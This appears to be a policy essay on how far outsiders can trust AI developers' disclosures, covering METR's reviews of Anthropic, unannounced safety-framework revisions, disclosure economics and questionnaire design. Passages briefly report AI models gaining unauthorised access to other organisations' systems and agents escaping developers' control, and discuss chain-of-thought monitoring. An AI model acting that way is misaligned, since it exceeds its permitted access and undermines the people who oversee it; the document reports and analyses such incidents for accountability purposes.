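According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish only a list of the kinds of evidence, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have read it differently, which outsiders cannot check without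 seeing the evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

The assessment also shows why an employee survey is a poor substitute for measurement. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff said its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the result, so people can work much faster without the company's models improving nearly as fast.

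### Mistakes the company had missed

Some of the errors reviewers found were much simpler. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) examined the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also objected to the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options.

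METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic's statement was apparently right, but the survey did little to support it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and published a second review covering the anticipated changes.

In another case, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which the company's own staff found in August while gathering files to share with METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then extended the search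 to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

July's count of three was honest but based on an incomplete search. The August risk report corrected another oversight, an 11-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) that the company had not noticed at the time. METR doesn't seem to have pointed out either problem, but at least for the fourth incident, having to hand over the records led the company to look at them again.

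### Comparing a policy with its earlier versions

An outsider needs no special access to check whether a developer is open about changes to its published promises. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, did this for developers' safety frameworks. Zhu collected the available public versions from the 12 developers that published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, 43 versions in all. Seven developers had revised theirs under a new version label. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions, using this method:

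1. find each commitment from the old version in the new one, and look for new commitments
2. record whether it stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document
3. count a change as material if it affects the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or the consequences
4. read the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and ask whether it would tell a reader that this commitment had changed in this direction

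The table shows how Zhu classified changes, using an invented example in which a framework promised safety tests every three months and the new version promises them every six. The shares cover revisions for which the developer published some account.

| Classification | What the developer's account might say | Share of material changes |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | "We now test every six months instead of every three" | 36% |
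| Partially announced | "We have updated our testing schedule" | 34% |
| Silent | Nothing about testing | 30% |

Developers' accounts of their revisions did not fully disclose 64% of the changes. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers did not fully disclose 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. They were less open about weakenings in seven of the eight revisions where Zhu could test the difference.

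The AI Safety Index's reviewers criticised the retreat from earlier pledges, and this finding suggests that many smaller changes go unannounced. It doesn't prove that companies hide them deliberately, since whoever writes the changelog may not know about every edit. Zhu points out that this would explain uneven omissions but not why weakenings go unmentioned more often. The pattern fits better with an organisation that wants to look stricter than it is, though people may also prefer to write about improvements.

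The exact percentages call for some caution. Under Zhu's rules, a change that made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weaker, which raises the three-quarters figure. A Claude model from Anthropic did the first round of coding, and Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 entries. Most of the resulting corrections changed "silent" to "partially announced", which lowered the lenient figure but left the strict one unchanged. Repeated runs of the model mostly gave the same results, but they could share the same mistakes, and no second person coded the changes independently. Zhu has published the coding sheets, so others can code the changes themselves.

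The best accounts came from Anthropic, which has published a full marked-up comparison with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. In the one such revision that Zhu traced, the markings showed all five material changes. Anthropic did worse with its Frontier Compliance Framework. The changelog covers four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so nobody can check the changelog against them. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Across the whole collection, developers had also replaced nine files with altered text while keeping the same address or version label.

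When a large developer changes its framework, California requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must send updates to the AI Office. Neither rule requires a list of what changed, and Zhu argues that both should. Without one, a company can justify a revision as "reflecting what we have learned" and not mention that it now tests half as often.

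### One subject, five indicators

Even on a single subject, developers disclose some things and omit others. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind report about monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. They chose five indicators from 21 candidates, including how easily a person can follow the written reasoning, whether outsiders may see it, and how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses.

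None of the three developers reports all five indicators, but at least one of them has reported each. This makes it harder for any of them to argue that an indicator is impossible to disclose. Their figures still aren't comparable, because they mostly use their own private tests and have no common method. An overall verdict that a company is "transparent about monitoring" would hide these gaps. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the exercise with reviewers who have access to more than the public documents.

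### Who controls the review

A reviewer inside a company sees much more than the public but still depends on the company's cooperation. In the acceleration assessment, METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public cannot tell whether the result would have been embarrassing. Unlike Britain's data protection regulator, METR cannot demand an answer in such a situation.

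The narrower October review had a different weakness. Reviewers who read only a company's internal report can judge whether its argument is coherent and whether the public version represents it fairly, but they are unlikely to notice a problem that the company left out of both.

Reviewers also have reason to worry about keeping their access to companies. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration work but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work.

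In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks such precautions are far from adequate. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

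METR's published criticisms are decent evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic tells it. In May, months before Gyges wrote, METR had found fault with the February report, and Anthropic allowed the critical October review to be published, though it could have vetoed it. But these criticisms don't resolve the last objection, because Anthropic could stop inviting METR after a bad report, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Readers would have no way to tell if a reviewer had softened a finding to keep being invited.

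### The case for keeping evidence private

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Giving evaluators deep access lets them report "evidence and reasoned conclusions" that the public would not otherwise get. If reviewers insisted on the right to publish everything, companies would probably show them less.

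The argument for redacting details about research acceleration is particularly strong. A detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its work could help competitors do the same, and people worried about the pace of AI development would not want that. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves.

Confidentiality has been less of a problem in other reviews. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators compared redacted and unredacted drafts and found the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The more serious redactions in November may therefore reflect the commercial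 sensitivity of the subject more than growing secrecy at Anthropic.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that verification works best when a company makes a standard claim that a reviewer can confirm or refute. AI companies rarely make such claims about losing control of their systems, and there is no settled method for measuring that risk, so a reviewer's verdict is largely a matter of judgement. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose evidence is hidden. METR states where a redaction affected its conclusions, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust, but this doesn't let other researchers test METR's reasoning or improve on it.

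### The White House commitment

In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic calls the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". The "or" leaves companies a lot of choice, since an evaluator might test one model for dangerous abilities, while an auditor would normally check whether the company keeps its promises.

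The clearest step since then came on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the team has six people, with company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face and others.

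It is unclear how much of this access resulted from the White House commitment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised the same month that the company would embed evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. METR's acceleration assessment, which began on 12 August, did not result from the commitment, and the October review took place under the older, more restrictive terms. Evaluators did gain access at Anthropic after the commitment, but neither of METR's autumn investigations there was an audit carried out because of it.

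## How much an answer or a silence tells a reader

Few readers will see the kind of evidence METR saw at Anthropic, so most have to judge a developer from its published answers and the questions it left blank. An answer helps them only if developers that lack the practice in question would probably have answered differently.

### What a "yes" is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much an answer tells a reader about whether a practice exists. It is the probability of the answer if the practice exists, divided by its probability if the practice doesn't. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) used such ratios to define good, bad and neutral news. An answer that is equally likely either way is neutral news and shouldn't change a reader's mind, whatever they believed beforehand.

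A reader applies the likelihood ratio by converting their belief to odds and multiplying those odds by the ratio. Someone who thinks it 50% likely that a developer has a practice starts at odds of 1 to 1. An answer with a likelihood ratio of 9.5 raises the odds to 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90%.

Almost any developer can answer yes to the question "Do you protect users' privacy during training?" A narrower question would be whether the developer removed opted-out users' chats before training a particular model, and which dated document records this. The percentages in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for frontier developers.

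| Answer | Developers with the practice who give it | Developers without it who give it | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to the vague question | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% | 15% |
| "Yes" to the narrow question | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% | 51% |
| "No" to the vague question | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 11% | 1% |
| A blank, on a question many skip | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 33% | 5% |

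A "yes" to the vague question is weak evidence even if no developer lies. The 60% may all do something for privacy and answer truthfully, just as almost any company can point to some step it takes to protect children.

A "no" to the same vague question is much more informative than a "yes", because a developer that follows the practice has little reason to deny it. So OpenAI's unflattering answers to the Future of Life Institute deserve more trust than its favorable ones.

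The last column shows that even a good answer can leave a sceptical reader undecided. A reader who began at 10%, perhaps because the developer had broken earlier promises, should be at about 51% after a "yes" to the narrow question.

Several answers are stronger evidence than one only if each gives the reader new information. Two independent answers, each with a ratio of 1.6, would together raise belief from 50% to about 71%. If the same employee ticks every box out of habit, the second tick adds nothing. Z.ai's five ticks for its emergency response are therefore weaker evidence than five independent answers would be. The sentences in xAI's training-data summary that match OpenAI's word for word are also weak evidence about xAI, because it could have used them whatever its practices were.

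Researchers have measured how often app privacy labels are wrong, but those rates don't carry over to frontier developers' questionnaires.

### The argument that silence is bad news

In the table, a blank lowers belief from 50% to 33%. A well-known economic argument implies that readers should often be much harsher.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can't lie, but may be vague or say nothing. A seller with three apples could truthfully say "at least three", so a buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's words, so the seller does best by giving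 the exact number.

Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly, a law against lying would be enough, and laws that require disclosure, like California's and the EU's, would add nothing.

When disclosure is costly, the process stops partway. Suppose developers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each developer knows its own, and disclosing it costs the equivalent of 10 points:

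1. If everyone is silent, readers assume the average, 50. Every developer above 60 then gains by disclosing, because its quality minus 10 is more than 50.
2. The silent developers now range from 0 to 60 and average 30, so everyone above 40 discloses.
3. The average of the rest falls to 20, then 15, then 12.5, and more developers disclose each time.
4. The process stops at 20. A developer there gets 20 − 10 = 10 if it discloses, and 10 if it stays silent, because the silent developers average 10.

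Every developer above 20 therefore discloses, and readers judge silent developers to be at 10. At a cost of 30, only developers above 60 disclose, and readers judge silent developers to be at 30. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody discloses, and readers learn nothing from silence.

### Testing the assumptions on AI developers

The argument holds only if readers can verify the answers. They can check IBM's claim to have released its model's weights, because anyone can download them, but they can't check Z.ai's claim to have held an emergency drill. If a developer that never held a drill can tick the same box, one that did hold a drill gains little by ticking it, and readers can't infer much from an empty box.

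Readers must also know that the developer has the information. In Grossman's example, buyers know the seller has counted the apples. But a developer with poor monitoring doesn't know how many incidents it had, and many app makers don't know what data their advertising components send. Their silence may reflect ignorance, which can itself be a bad sign but is different from hiding a known problem.

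Readers also have to notice that something is missing. Milgrom points out that the model in effect lets a buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". The EU's template comes close to this, since anyone can see that the list of crawled domain names isn't there. Incidents are at the other extreme, as readers had no visible gap to make them suspicious until the companies or the press revealed the cases of unauthorised access in 2026.

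Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. A reader should treat a developer's selected case studies of incidents the same way.

The assumption that disclosure costs are known and equal fits AI developers worst. If disclosure in the same example costs half of them 10 points and the other half 40, and readers can't tell which is which, readers should rate a silent developer at about 29, but its true quality could be anywhere from 0 to 69. The silent group would contain bad developers and some fairly good ones whose secrets are costly to reveal.

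How much disclosure could hurt a developer varies by topic as well as by company. Wan and colleagues argue that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data, and that companies may see their computing power as a competitive advantage. They also found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, while only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at the time. They explain that good test scores help to sell a model, but reports of its risks could expose the company to lawsuits. Silence about risk tests was therefore normal among these companies, so a reader can't infer much from it about how careful a developer is.

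However, Wan and colleagues don't think such pressures explain everything. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosures about how it built its model, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The researchers conclude that transparency is largely a matter of choice. This is partly convincing, but IBM's model was small and its customers are businesses, so it may have had less to lose from disclosure.

Developers with good news can also choose to keep quiet. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2005) shows that reporting good news can look bad when mediocre competitors could report it too, because the weakest of those with good news have the most to gain from announcing it. A developer that already has a good reputation may likewise see no need to report. This might partly explain why some prominent companies don't answer questionnaires, though none has given it as a reason.

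### What the silences turned out to hide

In several cases outsiders later learned what a company had left undisclosed, and some of it was harmless. When the Transparency Index team asked companies directly in 2024, several clarified that they had used no human labour to create training data. According to the unravelling argument, they would have announced such a harmless fact without being asked.

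Other silences did hide bad news, such as Meta's use of a pirate library and, according to the state of California, more than 80 cases in which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

These examples are too few to give a likelihood ratio, and the press and the courts are more likely to uncover scandals than harmless omissions. Still, the examples suggest that readers should treat silence as moderately bad news in general, and as worse news when a good answer would have been easy to give and easy to check. A company with a public whistleblowing policy can paste in a link within a minute, so a blank there is close to a "no". Readers can infer much less from a blank about computing power, because even a careful developer may want to keep the figure from its rivals.

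### Whether people are sceptical enough

Even when the other assumptions hold, unravelling fails if readers give silent developers the benefit of the doubt. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of this. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed the information when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told.

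The people withholding information also had accurate beliefs, on average, about how the others would react. They withheld more when they expected the others to be too trusting.

In the earlier example, with a disclosure cost of 10, suppose readers judge silent developers to be at 30 instead of 10. Only developers above 40 will then disclose. The silent ones will average 20, so readers will overrate them by 10 points on average. Developers between 20 and 40, who would have disclosed to sceptical readers, will now stay silent.

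The laboratory is a simplified setting, and professional investors or journalists may be warier than the participants. But Jin and colleagues found the problem when participants did not get repeated feedback, and readers of AI questionnaires get very little feedback. They seldom learn what a developer left out, and when they do, it may be years later in a court filing.

Scorers can make up for some of the missing scepticism by giving no credit for a blank answer, much as Grossman's buyers would. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute reused xAI's old survey answers, which weakened the incentive to answer because a company that can keep its earlier credit loses less by not responding.

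### When nobody can check the answer

Many answers in these questionnaires are what economists call cheap talk: statements that are easy to make and that nobody can verify. Unravelling doesn't apply to them, because a developer with no good news can invent some.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still carry information, but only in rough categories. Suppose quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer wants readers to believe it is 10 points better than it is. If readers trusted exact numbers, a developer at 40 would claim 50, and readers would soon stop trusting such numbers.

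The answers "weak" and "good" can both be credible if the line between them is at 30. Readers will then take "weak" to mean 15 on average and "good" to mean 65. A developer at 30 wants readers to believe 40, and has no preference between the two answers because each is 25 points away. Developers below 30 do better by admitting they are weak, because 65 is further than 15 from what they want readers to believe. If developers wanted to look only two points better than they are, their answers could credibly distinguish up to five categories. If they wanted to look 25 or more points better, readers could believe nothing they said.

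Sobel and Crawford also found that messages can be more informative the closer the two sides' interests are. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything when both sides want the same outcome, but messages convey nothing when their interests are directly opposed. A company that wants the best possible grade regardless of its practices has few interests in common with a reader who wants an accurate one. Aviation's confidential reports work better partly because NASA and the pilots both want to prevent crashes, and the pilots aren't ranked.

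Most developers' answers can't be fully verified, but a false answer can still have consequences for the developer. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this situation. A sender may have reason not to lie because an audit might expose the lie, because faking the evidence takes work, or because people dislike lying. In the model, nearly every sender still exaggerates somewhat, and readers allow for it. An honest sender would therefore be at a disadvantage, because readers would discount its answer too.

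Kartik's model also predicts that low-quality senders reveal themselves, while the highest-quality senders cluster on the most favourable answers. The Winter 2025 whistleblowing answers look much like this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose "Full" for protecting employees who report concerns outside the company, but the institute's later ratings on a similar question ranged from 0 to 10.

The exaggeration shrinks toward zero as the consequences of lying become more serious. That is a reason to trust a reply to a regulator that can impose fines more than the same words in a voluntary survey. But Kartik assumes that readers know roughly how much to discount an answer. Someone reading their first AI questionnaire doesn't, and may well take every "fully implemented" literally.

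### What totals and rankings hide

Combining answers into a score creates further problems, even if every answer is true. Two invented developers, C and D, have scores out of 100 for disclosure on three topics.

| | Training data | Privacy | Incidents | Equal weights | Training data counts double | Incidents count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| D | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

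If all topics are weighted equally, the developers tie, although they agree on only one. An author would probably give more weight to training data and prefer C. A hospital worried about failures would prefer D. Both preferences are reasonable, and no single set of weights is right for both readers.

C may still be worse than D on the topic where it scores higher. It could have scored 90 by admitting that it trained on pirated books, while D trained only on licensed ones and said little about them.

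Midjourney and xAI tied in this way in the 2025 Transparency Index, with 14 points each. Wan and colleagues report that their scores differ on 12 indicators, so each earned six points that the other didn't. Midjourney disclosed a little about its usage and users, while xAI scored nothing on those topics. xAI earned three of the four points for explaining how its model should behave, and Midjourney earned one.

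Changing the weights can reverse the order of better-known companies. OpenAI finished ahead of DeepSeek, 35 points to 32. On the 30 indicators covering data acquisition, data properties, computing power and basic model information, DeepSeek earned ten points and OpenAI one. If each of these indicators counted for one and a half points instead of one, DeepSeek would lead by 37 to 35.5. A reader interested mainly in risks, safety measures and monitoring after release would put OpenAI well ahead, because it earned 12 of the 17 points available in those areas and DeepSeek earned two.

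Other comparisons depend much less on how the indicators are weighted. Anthropic scored 11 points more than OpenAI, earning 13 that OpenAI didn't. OpenAI earned only two that Anthropic didn't, for its programme of rewards for reporting flaws and its policy on keeping and deleting data. A reader would have to weight those two indicators very heavily to put OpenAI first. But Google scored only two points more than Amazon. Google earned ten that Amazon didn't, and Amazon earned eight that Google didn't, so modest changes in the weights could reverse their order.

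Readers can't use some indicators to choose between companies, however heavily they are weighted, because either every company earned the point, as with change logs, or none did, as with the overlap between training data and tests.

### Comparing the seven cases

The last column of the table gives the strongest conclusion that each kind of disclosure normally supports by itself. A reader who finds outside evidence, as Kadrey's lawyers did, can draw a stronger one.

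| Case | Who asks | Whether developers must answer | Who checks | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Academics | No | Scorers judge whether an answer is specific enough, not whether it is true | The developer has, or has not, disclosed this information |
| Hiroshima framework | The OECD, for the G7 | No | OECD staff check eligibility, completeness and links | The developer has put this description on record |
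| AI Safety Index survey | A campaign group | No | Staff and reviewers can compare some answers with public documents | The developer claims this practice; if its policy is public, the policy does or doesn't contain it |
| Training-data laws | California and the EU | Yes | The EU can check the form and fine the developer, but doesn't check individual works | The developer has filled in, or left out, a required item |
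| Privacy answers | Britain's data protection regulator; app stores | The regulator can compel answers; the stores require a label | The regulator sees some evidence in private; researchers test what apps send | The company changed a document or made a promise; an app sent data that its label didn't declare |
| Incident reports | Governments, investors and the public | Only for incidents that meet a legal threshold | Victims, journalists and officials with subpoenas | The reported incident happened; a low count doesn't show that there were few |
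| Outside review | Evaluators such as METR | No, the company grants access | Evaluators read internal evidence, within limits the company can set | In the evaluators' judgement, the evidence they saw does or doesn't support the company's claim |

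## Design choices that make answers informative

A questionnaire's design can make it harder for a developer to give a good answer about a practice it doesn't follow. Few researchers have tested such designs on AI developers, so some of the most useful evidence comes from climate reporting. CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, collects answers from thousands of companies and runs what IESE Insight calls the world's largest platform for voluntary data on climate risk.

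### Asking for something specific

A narrow question gives answers that are easier to compare and to contradict, but whoever writes it has to know in advance what matters. A developer can answer it truthfully without mentioning a problem nobody thought to ask about. An open question lets the developer mention that problem, but also lets it respond with general principles instead of describing what it does. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *2025 AI CIC Progress Report* (2025), on an investor campaign for ethical AI, found that principles were becoming more common while details of how companies applied them "remain elusive". I would use a narrow question with a comment box, and not accept a comment in place of an answer.

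An answer that provides a document, a figure or a dated event rules out more possibilities than a yes. But a company may produce the paperwork without achieving the result. In *Are corporate carbon management practices reducing corporate carbon emissions?*, Doda, Gennaioli and colleagues (2015) used CDP answers for 2009 and 2010 and found "little compelling evidence" that common management practices were cutting emissions. They suggest that companies may not have reported in a standard way, that the effects may take time, or that the practices were not aimed closely enough at emissions. If the last explanation is right, a questionnaire should ask for outcomes as well as plans.

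An AI questionnaire needs to define precisely what counts as an incident or a user, and which dates it covers. Without such definitions, correct answers can differ widely. For example, a company can calculate the emissions from its electricity using either the average for the local grid or its own supply contracts. If it has a contract for wind power, it could correctly report a large figure by the first method and almost nothing by the second. But fixed definitions go out of date. One written for chatbots might not cover an agent that breaks into another company's systems. When a definition changes, companies could report figures under both versions for one year, so that readers can still follow the trend.

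Developers should also name the model and product each answer covers. OpenAI's "No" about training on interactions with "the AI model" would have misled fewer readers if the form had named ChatGPT. This detail would make the questionnaire longer, since 30 questions about four models in three products each would need 360 answers. Covering only the most widely used products would keep the number manageable, just as the Transparency Index asks about only the five largest data sources.

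### One question, six versions

The table revises a weak question step by step. Each version adds to the ones before it.

| Version | What it newly rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. Do you have an incident response plan? | Very little; a plan for failures of the office network would justify a "yes" |
| 2. On 31 December 2026, did you have a written plan for incidents in which this named model causes harm or gains unauthorised access? | Drafts, general IT plans and plans that cover only an older model |
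| 3. Attach the plan, with its date and version number, and mark anything you have removed. | A plan that exists only in the survey reply |
| 4. When did you last use or rehearse it? Give the date, the scenario and the time from detection to containment. | A plan that nobody has tried |
| 5. How many incidents did you record in 2026, how many did outsiders report first, and in how many did you follow the plan? | One well-handled incident standing in for a bad year |
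| 6. Name the executive who confirms these answers, and let an independent checker compare a random sample with your incident log. | Answers that no senior person has approved, and probably widespread errors in the figures |

Under version 4, Z.ai would have had to give the date and scenario of its emergency drill, and employees or others who took part could have disputed them.

Even version 6 misses incidents that the developer never detected or never logged. It may also take engineers and lawyers weeks to answer, whereas an employee can answer version 1 in a minute. Some developers will have good reasons to refuse version 3, because an attacker could learn from a full plan how the company monitors its models.

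### Recording what developers say

Suppose eight of 20 developers leave the question about rehearsals blank. If the form has separate codes for different reasons, readers might learn that three have never held a rehearsal, two don't know, one doesn't operate any models itself and two declined to answer. Readers can then criticise the first three without suspecting the developer that doesn't operate models of hiding something.

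CDP separates finished work from work in progress. Under its guidance, a company whose current figures are still with an outside verifier selects an answer for verification "underway" and attaches the previous year's statement. AI developers could use a similar code, since many of the Hiroshima reports did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Developers could also use "not applicable" to avoid a question, so the form should require a reason for that answer.

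Scorers also have to decide how many points each code earns. Wan and colleagues generally give the point when a contract forbids a developer to disclose something, provided the developer is clear about the contract. This rewards candour, but readers can wrongly take the point to mean that the developer disclosed the information. A separate mark for "explained why not" would avoid that.

Publishing full answers beside the scores lets outsiders find mistakes that the scorers missed. Clarity AI's *1 in 5 companies have disparities between CDP GHG emissions reporting* compares 1,473 emissions figures that 859 companies gave CDP in 2022 with the figures in their own annual or sustainability reports. The mismatches did not consistently make companies look better or worse, which suggests that many were errors. However, companies write more guardedly when competitors and journalists will read their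 answers.

A version history takes little work to keep and shows which commitments were dropped. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2023) followed 1,041 companies that had told CDP about emissions targets ending in 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets, and the targets of another 320 disappeared. The media covered only three of the failures. A form that listed last year's commitments, with a question about what had happened to each, would have made the 320 disappearances obvious, and it would do the same for the unannounced changes that Zhu found in AI safety frameworks. Anthropic has proposed that developers keep old versions of their frameworks for at least five years, but readers will benefit only if they can see those versions.

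### Signatures, checks and penalties

An executive who has to sign the answers has a reason to question the engineers first, but a signature does little to stop the company from leaving things out. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 AI-related 8-K filings, in which American listed companies announce important events. An officer signs each filing, and investors can sue over false statements, yet about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. Some imbalance is natural because companies often use these filings to announce good news, but legal responsibility doesn't guarantee a balanced account.

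Random checks make lying risky without requiring an audit of every answer. If four of a developer's 40 answers are false, a checker who tests ten at random has about a 70% chance of testing at least one of the four. If only one is false, the chance of testing it is 25%.

Climate reporting gives some support for outside checks. Clarity AI found mismatches at 27% of companies without third-party verification and still found them at 15% of those with it. MIT Sloan's *Without the use of third-party auditors in carbon reporting, companies report lower* (2024) describes research, also based on Clarity AI's data, in which unaudited companies reported lower and less reliable emissions. Neither finding proves that the checks caused the difference, because companies that pay for verification may keep better records anyway.

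The verifier also has to be independent. CDP's *Frequently Asked Questions: Verification* excludes organisations that gathered the data or will use it, and CDP ties its top points for these questions to verified emissions. Carbon verifiers have established standards, but nobody has an equivalent for a claim such as "our misalignment risk is low", so verifiers should start with facts such as the date of a drill.

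The penalty needed to deter false answers depends on how many answers are checked. Suppose a false answer is worth $500,000 to a developer, a checker tests ten of its 40 answers, and a test always exposes a lie. The fine would have to exceed $2 million to make lying unprofitable. California's limit is $1 million per violation, so the checker would have to test more than half the answers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting would push developers to set up proper reporting processes. Sanctions could also push developers towards answers too vague to be false, so they work best when the answer must be a date or a number.

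### Showing different readers different amounts

Tiered disclosure means giving the public, vetted researchers and regulators different amounts of detail. The incident question could work like this:

| Reader | What the reader would see |
|---|---|
| The public | The plan's date, the last rehearsal, the number of incidents, and a note of what the developer withheld and why |
| Vetted researchers | Descriptions of individual incidents, and the method for estimating how many went undetected |
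| The regulator | The complete plan, the monitoring system and any weaknesses not yet fixed |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes a similar arrangement for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers would publish the research question, general method, main findings and limitations of each study. Trusted experts would also see detailed threat scenarios and methods. Information about specific weaknesses would be limited to those responsible for fixing them until the developer had fixed them or a set time, such as 12 months, had passed. These divisions are sensible, but they come from discussions among the companies that would be withholding the information.

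Security is a good reason to keep some safety details private, but not all of them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that a description of how a company trains a model to behave well will generally not reveal specific weaknesses, whereas details of its monitoring might. Developers may also stay quiet because disclosure would show that their safeguards are weak. Reporting privately to a regulator spares them bad publicity, but the regulator can still find the safeguards inadequate.

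Trade secrets are harder to deal with because almost any valuable information a company keeps confidential can qualify. Companies have claimed secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and workforce diversity figures (Hattingh, 2025, *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*). Hattingh criticised bills then before four American states under which developers could redact whatever they considered necessary to protect their secrets, with no procedure for contesting the redactions. Hattingh proposed an exception for information the public needs to understand catastrophic risks, and a review in which the attorney general could challenge a redaction and the developer could suggest another way to disclose the substance.

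A government that promises AI developers too much secrecy now could have trouble publishing their answers later. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the US Supreme Court protected data that Monsanto had given a regulator under an assurance of confidentiality, but not data it supplied after the law had changed.

Developers can also misuse the tiers by putting embarrassing facts in the most restricted one. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for a leading AI conference, would let a confidential panel overrule the authors' choice of tier. It also would not count a paper as an empirical safety paper if its main result rested on evidence in the most restricted tier. Questionnaires should adopt the second rule in some form. Under such a rule, Google would have received less than full marks for a whistleblowing protection that no outsider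 could read.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes four levels of publicity for outside reviews: none, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. A developer could also have the right to block the findings but still have to disclose the review's purpose and dates. The public would then at least know that something had been withheld.

### Partnership on AI's recommendations

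Tiers determine who may see an answer, but someone still has to work out what each reader needs. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from a non-profit organisation, treats information as material "if it helps someone make a decision." The draft covers any company that develops or uses AI, and is meant to help with existing financial and sustainability reports, not to create a new standard. Its four parts cover governance, strategy, the management of risks and other effects, and metrics and targets.

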